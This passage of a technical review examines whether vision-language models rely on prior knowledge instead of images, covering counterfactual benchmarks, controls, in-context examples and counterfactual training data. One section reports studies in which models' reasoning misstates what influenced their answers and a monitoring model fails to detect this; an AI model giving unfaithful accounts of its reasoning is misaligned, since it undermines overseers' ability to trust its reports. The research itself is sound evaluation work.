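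When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points. They note that an unblurred leg or feather can still reveal the animal, and that stronger blurring would make it unclear whether the parts belonged to one animal or several. The 2025 models also started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed accuracy or the prior-answer rate, so the picture alone must be enough to trigger the usual number. In VLMBias, however, where the counting questions don't name the animal or brand, writing the name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

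### Warnings, reasoning and closer views

Changing the prompt raises accuracy by only a few points. On VLMBias, telling models to answer only from what is visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered and might show unrealistic numbers, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points to 53.8%. People given the same warning scored 97.8%, almost the same as without it.

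Their four experiments had similar effects on CounterCount's altered pictures, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Prior-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything but the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch reasoning on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

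The reasoning result comes from a single run with small and large versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. It doesn't show how much reasoning would help GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

Other comparisons suggest a larger benefit from reasoning. Qwen3-VL comes in two variants, one trained to reason before answering and one not. Across both question types on CDH-Bench's altered images, the reasoning variant led by 17 points at the smallest size and by about 8 at the three larger sizes. In VLMBias, the three reasoning models counted chess pieces correctly 27–44% of the time, compared with 9% for the other two models. But they did no better than the other two on the animals, where o3 and o4-mini scored below 1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero.

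Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of reasoning models by the length of the reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the prior-answer rate kept falling. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the drop in accuracy, because a model may reason for longer about questions that are harder for it. The model o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

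Giving o4-mini software to crop and enlarge images raised its accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used the tools for just 30% of the questions. When it did use them, it was right about half the time, but this may overstate how much the tools help, since the model chose when to use them. On altered animals, it was still right only 8.3% of the time.

Sun and colleagues removed this choice by giving the models an enlarged view of the relevant area. The better of two such views raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5. Five of the six open-weight models did slightly worse even with their better view, and the sixth gained half a point.

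Seven of the eight models improved when shown the ordinary and altered pictures together, without being told which was which. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points, but Gemma-3-12B, the exception, lost 8.0. Most models, however, did worse on objects with a missing part, perhaps because the complete object beside it reinforced their bias toward the object's usual appearance.

### Whether the model has the evidence inside it

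A model might miscount legs because it doesn't detect the extra leg, or because it detects the leg but doesn't use that information when answering. Vo and colleagues tested these explanations on LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model in which one part turns the image into numbers and a language model uses them to answer. A simple classifier trained on these numbers distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right only 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for nearly every five-legged animal.

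The information was therefore probably available to the language model. But an image generator had made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the classifier could have learned to recognise edit artefacts instead of legs. A second test with four or five plain rectangles avoided this problem. The classifier scored 99.4% and the complete model 65.5%, so the model also failed to use information about shapes that have no usual number.

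Alzahrani and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 20% more. The extra attention may not have caused the correct answers, because parts that are easy to see may attract more attention and also be easier to count.

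To test for an effect, the researchers changed the weights in a small share of the model's attention units, or heads. They multiplied the weights of the counted parts by a factor α and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If the parts had a share *w* of the attention, their new share was

α*w* / (α*w* + 1 − *w*).

With α = 3, a 10% share becomes 25%. In some settings, the researchers also blocked these heads from using the rest of the image.

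All 14 open-weight models improved, by between 0.9 and 5.8 points, but the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best result on the same pictures. Choosing the best of 12 would tend to produce a small gain even if the change were ineffective, and 0.9 points is five pictures out of 554. The researchers describe the result as an upper bound. It supports the view that models underuse some of the information they encode, but the gain is small compared with the 42-point drop.

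### Larger and newer models

Larger models store more facts, which could make them more likely to recall an answer, but they may also use the image better. In 2025, Vo and colleagues found signs of the first effect. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the prior answer 52.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The larger version of Pixtral also gave the prior answer more often than the smaller one.

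In the 2026 results, however, larger models mostly did better. On CDH-Bench, the non-reasoning Qwen3-VL improved from 36.2% at 2 billion parameters to 50.8% at 32 billion. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in every open-weight family except Gemma-3. Gemma-3 was also the exception on PriVE-Bench, where it fell from 39.7% at 12 billion parameters to 30.5% at 27 billion, while the larger versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 did better by about nine and ten points. Since Gemma-3 was the exception on two different sets of pictures, the cause is probably something about how it was built or trained.

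Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-5 scored 30.7% on VLMBias, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the five models originally tested. More than half of that gain came from counting chess pieces, where GPT-5 reached 84.7%. It scored only 4.8% on the altered animals. Grok 4, another model from 2025, scored 17.7% overall.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on CDH-Bench, answering correctly on 81.7% of the altered images with four options and 90.3% with yes/no questions. GPT-5.4 scored 58.9% and 63.7% on the same images. Both models did far better than the 2025 models, which failed almost completely on VLMBias, but the two benchmarks use different images and questions, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Gemini's scores do show that a large drop is not inevitable for a VLM. Claude Sonnet 5, released after Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5% on CounterCount, so large drops had not disappeared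 by mid-2026, at least for models answering without reasoning.

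## Telling a shortcut from other causes of an accuracy drop

A model that loses 40 points of accuracy on altered pictures may be relying on prior knowledge, but a large drop can have other causes. The table lists the main ones, with a control for each and the result expected if that explanation is correct. Several causes can contribute to one drop, so a control often reduces the share that a shortcut could explain without showing whether the model uses one.

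| Possible cause | Control | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Hide whatever suggests the prior answer | Most errors are the prior answer, and accuracy rises once the clue is hidden |
| Wrong labels | Keep only samples that people answer as intended without knowing the label | The drop disappears |
| Harder perception | Make the same change to something that has no usual answer | Accuracy falls about as much, and the errors spread over several answers |
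| Missing skill | Test the skill on simple shapes, then give the model worked examples | The model fails on the shapes too, and the examples don't help |
| Edit artefacts | Run the factual picture through the same editor without changing its content | Accuracy falls on these pictures too |
| Unfamiliar images | Ask about something in the altered picture that the edit left alone | Accuracy falls on these questions too |
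| Question wording | Ask the question in several ways, including with "yes" and "no" reversed | The size of the drop depends on the wording |

### Wrong labels and harder perception

Label errors could explain BERT's five-point drop in accuracy on revised film reviews, but not a 40-point drop on samples that people have checked. Wang and colleagues kept only altered pictures that blinded annotators had approved, yet Qwen3-VL 32B, an open-weight VLM, scored about 26 points lower on these than on the factual pictures.

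An edited picture can be correctly labelled and still be harder to read than the original, since five legs take more counting than four. One way to check for this is to look at edits that shouldn't make the task harder. Three legs are no harder to count than four, yet the models tested on CounterCount gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with parts removed.

Another check is to test the same skill on objects that have no usual number. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 32B to count one to eight circles among other shapes, it was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for altered animals with one to five legs. But circles are easier to tell apart than legs, so this comparison doesn't rule out a problem with perception. A better control would keep the animal pictures and change something else.

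### Worked examples as a test for a missing skill

Wang and colleagues added a few pictures of animals with the correct leg counts to the prompt. This technique, called in-context learning, does not alter the model itself. The examples should not help much if the model cannot count legs, but they may be enough to make it count if it can do so but tends to recall the usual number.

The researchers used 650 factual and 510 altered pictures, covering leg counts, animal colours, sign shapes, directions and relative positions. They balanced the examples across the possible answers, and between factual and altered pictures where they could. Each score with examples is an average over ten different example sets.

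With sixteen examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on factual ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for this model and a much smaller version.

| Task | 8B, altered | 8B, factual | 235B, altered | 235B, factual |
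|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +8.6 | 0.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | −3.4 | +7.8 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The smaller room for improvement on factual pictures doesn't explain the difference. The 32B version's accuracy on factual pictures started at about 87% and fell slightly, while its accuracy on altered ones rose from about 61% to 76%. Its accuracy drop shrank from 26 points to 9. For Gemma-4 31B, a model from another family, the drop shrank from 21 points to just over one.

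The exact gains are uncertain because some published figures disagree. For example, the 32B model's gain on altered colours is 15.3 points in one place, but the accuracies in another imply 26.7 points. All the figures show larger gains on altered pictures for the large models.

The length of the prompt doesn't explain the improvement either. On factual and altered leg pictures together, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% without examples and 54.4% with sixteen. It scored 28.4% when blank images replaced the example pictures and 25.2% when the examples were about the shapes of traffic signs.

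The examples may have helped partly because many of them contained altered animals, from which the model could infer that such animals were common in this test. But sixteen examples of counting circles, which contain no such hint, produced about half of the full gain, raising accuracy to 43.5%. Being reminded to count therefore seems to help even without the hint.

Wang and colleagues also tested more directly whether recognising the animal causes the error. A VLM divides a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. The researchers used a tool to translate these numbers into approximate words, then blocked the patches that translated to the animal's name, such as "peacock", while the model answered. With no examples in the prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of other patches lowered it to 28.2%. This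 is good evidence that the animal's identity contributed to the model's counting errors.

#### Where the method reaches its limits

A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, especially in a small model. Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in 32 examples so that they no longer matched the pictures. On the simple shapes, this lowered the 235B model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2B model's accuracy hardly changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The small model was apparently making little use of the examples' content, so correct examples could not have revealed a skill it had but wasn't using.

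Adding examples to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy on a task it can do without them. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time without examples and 23.3% of the time with 16. The researchers suggest that the length of the prompts may be responsible, since 16 or 32 pictures with text can exceed 100,000 tokens.

Apart from any shortcut, the models also seem to be weak at counting. The examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. In a separate test with 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior answer could interfere, the examples did not consistently help, and they lowered accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes. Sixteen examples do not appear to teach a model to count, which supports the view that the gains on animals came from a skill it already had. But after seeing the examples, Qwen3-VL 32B was still right on only 35.8% of the altered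 animals, compared with 70.1% for Gemma-4 31B. A shortcut may not be the only cause of the remaining errors.

### Edit artefacts and regenerated originals

Edited text can differ from ordinary text in ways a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original film reviews from the revisions their workers wrote. BERT was right 77.3% of the time and the SVM 67.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

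The inference sentences contained fewer clues to whether they had been revised. Two-thirds of those examples were revisions, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% when workers had revised the premises and 69.7% when they had revised the hypotheses.

These results show that the reviews contain traces of editing, but not that the traces caused any errors. BERT may have identified the revisions by their clumsy wording or by praise for horror films, which is more common in the revisions. Also, a model trained only on originals could not have learned to associate these traces with a label. The traces are a greater concern when the training data includes edited examples.

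As a precaution, Wang and colleagues also passed the factual pictures through Gemini, the generator they used for the counterfactual ones. If a model did badly only because Gemini's pictures have an odd texture, it should do equally badly on both versions, and accuracy would not drop between them.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of such processing alone. Qwen3.5-9B had to decide whether a picture entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 500 pictures, an image editor removed an object in one version and was told to preserve everything in another. The table shows how often the model's answer to each version differed from its answer to the original.

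| How the model answered | Picture reproduced | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| After writing out its reasoning | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removing the object added 5.8 points in both cases. Without the control, a tester might have attributed the full 13.8% change rate in the second row to the missing object, although 8 points of it occurred when nothing was missing.

However, reproducing a picture doesn't test for every artefact. To give a dog a fifth leg, an editor has to invent the leg and join it to the body, which may leave a visible flaw that a reproduced four-legged dog wouldn't have. A closer control would be an equally difficult edit that leaves the number of legs unchanged, such as adding a collar or a second tail.

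### Rewriting twice so that errors cancel

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to give both versions of a text similar editing errors. They wanted to measure how much one property of a language model's response, such as its length, affects the score a reward model gives it. Developers use these scores to train the language model.

They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to change the property, and then rewrite the result to change it back. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left the original out of the calculation. If *R* is the score, the estimated effect for a response that has the property is

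*R*(rewritten twice) − *R*(rewritten once),

because the second rewrite restores the property. For a response that lacks the property, the order of subtraction is reversed.

The researchers tested this on a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typing errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

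Across the dataset, the estimates based on a single rewrite became increasingly wrong as Reber and colleagues added typing errors, but those based on two rewrites stayed close to zero. For real reward models, simply comparing long and short responses suggested a much larger effect of length than *RATE* did, so some of the apparent preference for long responses may come from other ways they differ from short ones.

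Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriting errors don't depend on the direction of the change, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when adding the property as when removing it. The second is that the errors change the score by the same amount whether or not the property is present.

A tester could apply the same idea to images by turning a yellow banana green and then yellow again, and comparing a model's answers to the two edited pictures. Both would contain traces of recolouring, which a yellow banana reproduced without a colour change would lack. But the assumptions are less plausible for images than for text. Restoring the usual colour may be easier than removing it, and the second edit may add damage, such as blur, to that left by the first. In text, a typing error corrected in the first rewrite leaves nothing for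 the second to correct.

### Unfamiliar images and question wording

Altered pictures are unusual, and a model may do worse on unusual pictures in general. Wang and colleagues' direction task shows how hard it can be to tell this from a shortcut. Objects in the factual pictures faced forward, backward, left or right, while those in the altered pictures always faced up or down. Qwen3-VL 32B was right on 93.3% of the factual pictures and 45.9% of the altered ones. It may have relied on which way this kind of object usually faces, or it may have had trouble with upward and downward poses whatever the object.

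When the researchers replaced each picture with a short description of the object, the model chose the correct direction for 42.1% of the factual examples and 2.7% of the altered ones, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six directions. The model therefore favored the usual directions even without a picture. It scored 78.2% on abstract objects that faced in all six directions, so a general difficulty with the answers "up" and "down" is unlikely. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, these results can't separate expectations about a particular object from the rarity of the pose. Separating them would require objects that usually face up, such as a rocket, and altered versions that face sideways.

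To test the effect of wording, the researchers added a sentence stating the expected answer, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", before the question. This lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy across factual and altered leg pictures from 33.0% to 28.9%, but the model had made most of the errors without the sentence. Sixteen examples raised accuracy by 22.1 points with the sentence and 20.7 points without it, so they also helped when the wording encouraged the wrong answer.

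### When relying on prior knowledge is reasonable

Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. Nearly every dog has four legs, and a shadow or a tail can look like a fifth, so a model that detects five legs might be more accurate if it answers "four". If so, a test full of five-legged dogs penalises models for a strategy that usually gives the right answer.

A short calculation shows when this is true. Let π be the share of dogs in pictures that have five legs, and suppose all the others have four. Let *h* be the chance that a model's first impression is "five" when the dog has five legs, and *e* the chance that it is "five" when the dog has four. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a dog that seems to have five legs really does is

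π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*e*).

| Five-legged dogs (π) | Correct impressions of "five" (*h*) | False impressions of "five" (*e*) | Probability of five legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

In the first row, 100,000 pictures would contain 100 five-legged dogs, of which 95 look five-legged to the model. Another 4,995 dogs look five-legged but have four legs, so the model should answer "four" for all 5,090. In the second row, the pictures are clear enough that false impressions are very rare, so the model should answer with the number of legs it detects. The pictures in the third row are as unclear as those in the first, but five-legged dogs are as common as in many tests.

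The main reply to the objection is that the test pictures are clear, as in the second row. People also expect dogs to have four legs, yet they scored 97.5% on CounterCount's altered pictures. This reply is not conclusive, because those people knew to expect altered pictures, and a model can have a higher *e* than a person looking at the same picture. Vo and colleagues' classifier, which used a VLM's internal numbers to tell four legs from five, was wrong about 5% of the time. At that error rate, "four" would be the best answer because five-legged dogs are so rare.

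However, if models were combining probabilities in this way, a warning that altered pictures were common should change their answers considerably. In the calculation, raising π from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 raises the probability from 2% to 95%. When Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models a warning about altered pictures, accuracy rose by only about four points. The warning didn't specify how common such pictures were, but the small effect suggests that many models don't adjust probabilities as the calculation requires. Wang and colleagues' examples had a larger effect on big models, perhaps partly because the examples showed how common the altered pictures were.

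The objection also cannot explain errors where there is no usual answer, such as the same VLM's trouble telling four plain rectangles from five.

The right value of π also depends on why someone is asking. Few people need a model to count the legs of an ordinary dog, and someone who asks may have noticed something odd, so five-legged dogs may be more common among the pictures people ask about than among all pictures. A model that always gives the usual answer could be right about nearly every picture in a large collection and still miss every exception.

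### Whether a model's explanation can replace the test

Asking a model why it gave an answer, or reading its reasoning, would be simpler but less reliable, because recent experiments show that such accounts are often wrong or incomplete. A model that writes that it counted the legs one by one may not have used the picture.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) tested VLMs on mathematics problems contained entirely in an image, using only problems that the models usually solved without a hint. It added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." Most kinds of hint made the models choose the suggested wrong answer more often.

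A second model then read the reasoning and judged what had influenced the answer. When its prompt mentioned a possible hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on models trained to reason. When it had to decide only whether an answer came mainly from the text or the image, it often failed, because the long, fluent reasoning made the hinted answer seem to come from the image. The reasoning of models without this training was shorter, and its conflicts with the image were easier to spot. A tester who doesn't yet know which shortcut to look for has the harder task of judging the reasoning without a known hint.

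Reasoning can also introduce errors. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted one false statement about the picture at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested ten open-weight models on questions about natural scenes that the models could answer unaided. Accuracy was 94% when the inserted statement had no content. When the statement was false, the models recovered on only 50% of the questions, compared with 86% when the evidence was text instead of a picture. The models still attended to the picture but almost never questioned the statement. A description of the picture in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model checked the picture.

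*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* instead removes an object and checks whether the explanation mentions it. If explanations were accurate, models should mention an object more often when removing it changes their answer probabilities a lot. Across eight VLMs, the average correlation between mentions and probability changes was 0.30 and 0.26 on the two datasets when the models answered before explaining, but only 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first. Part of this difference may be noise, since even reproducing the picture changed more answers when the models reasoned first.

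Models are also poor at predicting the effect of an input they haven't seen. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld part of the input from ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model for its answer and for the answer it would give with the full input, then supplied the full input. The table shows how often the models predicted that their answer would change and how often it did, as medians over the models and the two possible missing inputs.

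| Task | Inputs | Predicted to change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a film's genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Classify a function as even or odd | Text and image of the same function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Find the maximum flow through a network | Text and image of the same network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Answer a question about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

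The film result is partly due to strict scoring, because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. A looser rule lowered the figure from 70.1% to 62.9%. The prompt also included a remark that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that remark, two of the models predicted changes for 32.0% of the films instead of 10.3%. For the function and network tasks, predicting no change was reasonable, since both inputs contained the same information. The predictions were wrong because the models could not read both inputs equally well.

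When a model said it didn't have enough information to name a film's genres, supplying the missing input changed its answer 77.6% of the time. But the models gave this warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed. A tester could therefore take a warning seriously but should not treat its absence as evidence that the missing input doesn't matter.

The driving questions gave a more favourable result, although there were only 55 of them. Human annotations identified which cameras showed the evidence for each answer. When a model named one set of cameras as decisive, that set was correct 97.3% of the time. When Javadov and colleagues inferred the decisive set from which cameras alone reproduced the model's answer, it was correct 86.9% of the time. The models could evidently tell where the evidence was, but this doesn't show that they had used it.

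A model's explanation can still help a tester choose what to edit. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked a VLM for an answer and its reason, then edited the feature the model had named. For example, if the model had cited a yellow traffic light, they made the light green and asked again. A language model judged whether the new answer and explanation both fitted the edit. Over 120 questions, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 means that both always fitted.

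The choice of judge matters, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as both judge and editor. Some unchanged answers may also be correct. In one example from the editing instructions, a model identifies a firefighter by the hose and protective clothing, and the edit replaces the hose with a cello. The person may still be a firefighter, so a model that keeps its answer could be relying on the clothing.

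## Whether training on counterfactual pairs removes the shortcut

If a test reveals a shortcut, the edited examples can also be used as training data to remove it. In 2019, adding revised film reviews to the training data raised the SVM's accuracy on revised reviews by more than 30 points, but the same group of workers had written both the training and the test revisions.

Four short reviews show why the method should work. The first two are originals, and the last two are their counterfactual versions.

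| Review | Opinion | Genre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An awful horror film | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A great romance | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A great horror film | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| An awful romance | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a classifier predicts the label as *p* × opinion + *q* × genre. Any weights with *p* + *q* = 1 fit the two original reviews perfectly, so a classifier that uses only the genre fits them as well as one that uses only the opinion. Fitting the revised reviews also requires *p* − *q* = 1, so the only solution is *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which gives the genre no weight.

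Counterfactual pairs can also be made by changing the shortcut feature and keeping the label. In the review example, changing the genre and keeping the opinion would have produced the same two new reviews. *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of edit to hospital notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to diagnose a condition from the caregiver's writing style. The researchers rewrite each note in the other caregivers' styles and keep the diagnosis as the label. They prove that, with perfect rewrites and enough data, this is equivalent to training on notes in which style and diagnosis are unrelated.

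This approach requires knowing the spurious feature in advance and rewriting the text without adding false facts. If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model may treat the readings as part of that caregiver's style and invent them when rewriting text about other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore also give the model information from the patient's records, and assume that this accounts for any other link between the caregiver and the text.

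### The case for training on both versions

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would use a spurious clue when real evidence is available. In their simplest example, a hidden common cause affects both the evidence and the clue, but the label depends only on the evidence. If the evidence is measured without error, a linear model gives the clue no weight.

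That changes if the measurement is noisy. Let *s* be the variance of the noise, and set every other variance and every effect in the example to 1. The least-squares weights are then

- 3 / (3 + 2*s*) for the evidence
- *s* / (3 + 2*s*) for the clue.

Without noise, the evidence gets a weight of 1 and the clue gets 0. With *s* = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and with *s* = 3 they are equal. The model uses the clue to compensate for noise in the evidence. The words of a review are not noisy, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents their meaning imperfectly, which has a similar effect. Counterfactual editing breaks the link between the evidence and the clue, so the clue gets no weight however noisy the evidence is.

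By the same reasoning, adding noise to the evidence should make a model rely more on clues and do worse on text from other sources. Adding noise to the clues should lower accuracy on that text less. The researchers tested this by replacing words in the original training reviews with random ones, either the words that workers had edited to reverse the sentiment or all the others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews.

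| Words replaced | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Although the edited words made up the smaller part of most reviews, losing them hurt performance on Yelp far more than losing the other words did. Losing the other words slightly helped the SVM on Yelp but still hurt BERT. The pattern did not appear when the researchers chose the words by a model's attention or gradients, so the workers had apparently identified evidence that these automatic methods missed.

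This experiment shows that the edited words matter, but a more direct test is to train on the pairs and measure accuracy on unedited text from other sources. The next table gives the results of this test, with 3,400 training reviews in each case. The last column in each group gives the best result from four programs that automatically reverse a review's sentiment.

| Test texts | SVM, originals only | SVM, human pairs | SVM, best program | BERT, originals only | BERT, human pairs | BERT, best program |
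|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.5 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| Tweets | 63.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 79.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.9 | 85.6 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 84.7 |

Training on the human-edited pairs improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points on unedited texts, so the classifiers had learned more than the workers' editing habits. But better accuracy in a new setting is an imperfect measure of whether a shortcut is gone, because some spurious clues still work there. Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may hold for audiobooks but not for kitchen appliances.

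### No advantage on inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reached the opposite conclusion for inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and revised pairs from the 2019 study, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals. They tested each trained model on MNLI, an inference dataset with premises from ten sources.

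The revised pairs helped when added to the 1,700 originals, but the combined set was no better than the same number of ordinary pairs, perhaps partly because revisions repeat most of the original wording. The combined set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for revisions as training data if revising an example takes as long as writing a new one.

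MNLI's creators collected its hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so the same shortcuts may work on both. A model that had stopped using them might therefore gain little on MNLI. The result is good evidence about how much the data improves general accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether the shortcuts remained.

### When editors change only part of the evidence

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In one of its examples, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

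If the editor changes only the verb, "two" appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. Genre stopped predicting the label in the four film reviews for the same reason, but here the word matters. A model trained on such pairs may check the verb and ignore the number.

Joshi and He analysed this with a linear model. Suppose the evidence has two parts, and editors change only the first. There is also a spurious clue. Each of these features is positive on average for one label and equally negative for the other, with random variation of variance 1. Call the square of that average the feature's strength. The evidence has a total strength of 1, of which the edited part contributes *m*, and the clue also has a strength of 1. Least-squares training then gives these weights, as multiples of each feature's average:

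| Training data | Edited evidence | Unedited evidence | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Originals and complete edits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Originals and incomplete edits | 1/(1 + *m*) | 0 | 0 |

Complete edits produce the ideal model. To compare the other two with it, the researchers use test data in which the clue is unrelated to the label, and calculate the mean squared difference between each model's predictions and the ideal model's. For the model trained on originals, this error is 1/6. For the one trained on incomplete edits, it works out as

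(1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)).

Incomplete edits are therefore worse than no edits when editors change less than half of the evidence, weighted by strength (*m* < 1/2). Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but one step of their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited evidence that arises because both depend on the label.

The threshold also depends on how misleading the clue is in the test data. If its relation to the label is fully reversed there, the error of the model trained on originals rises to 7/18, and training on incomplete edits is worse only when *m* is below 1/8. Training on imperfect edits is therefore more worthwhile when relying on the shortcut would cause more errors.

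#### Testing on other kinds of edit

Joshi and He tested whether real models behave this way. They sorted the 2019 inference edits by type, trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on pairs of each type. For comparison, they trained a separate RoBERTa model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number word changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
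|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on negation edits by 14. The negation test had only 80 examples, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to other types of edit, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with some of them.

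The damage is avoidable. When the researchers used 7,000 training examples, a tenth of them insertions, accuracy on negation edits was the same as with ordinary data alone. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, including 683 word replacements among 9,427 training examples improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Accuracy on insertions rose from 57.1% to 66.8%, although none of the training edits were insertions.

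With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI also rose as the training data included more types of edit. But beyond about 2,000 examples, training on ordinary SNLI data worked better than training on augmented data, perhaps because additional revisions mostly repeated the same kinds of change. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

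#### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Revisions can also make an existing clue more predictive. In SNLI, a negation word in the hypothesis is associated with the contradiction label. Joshi and He found that this link was stronger in the revised pairs, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to contradict a premise.

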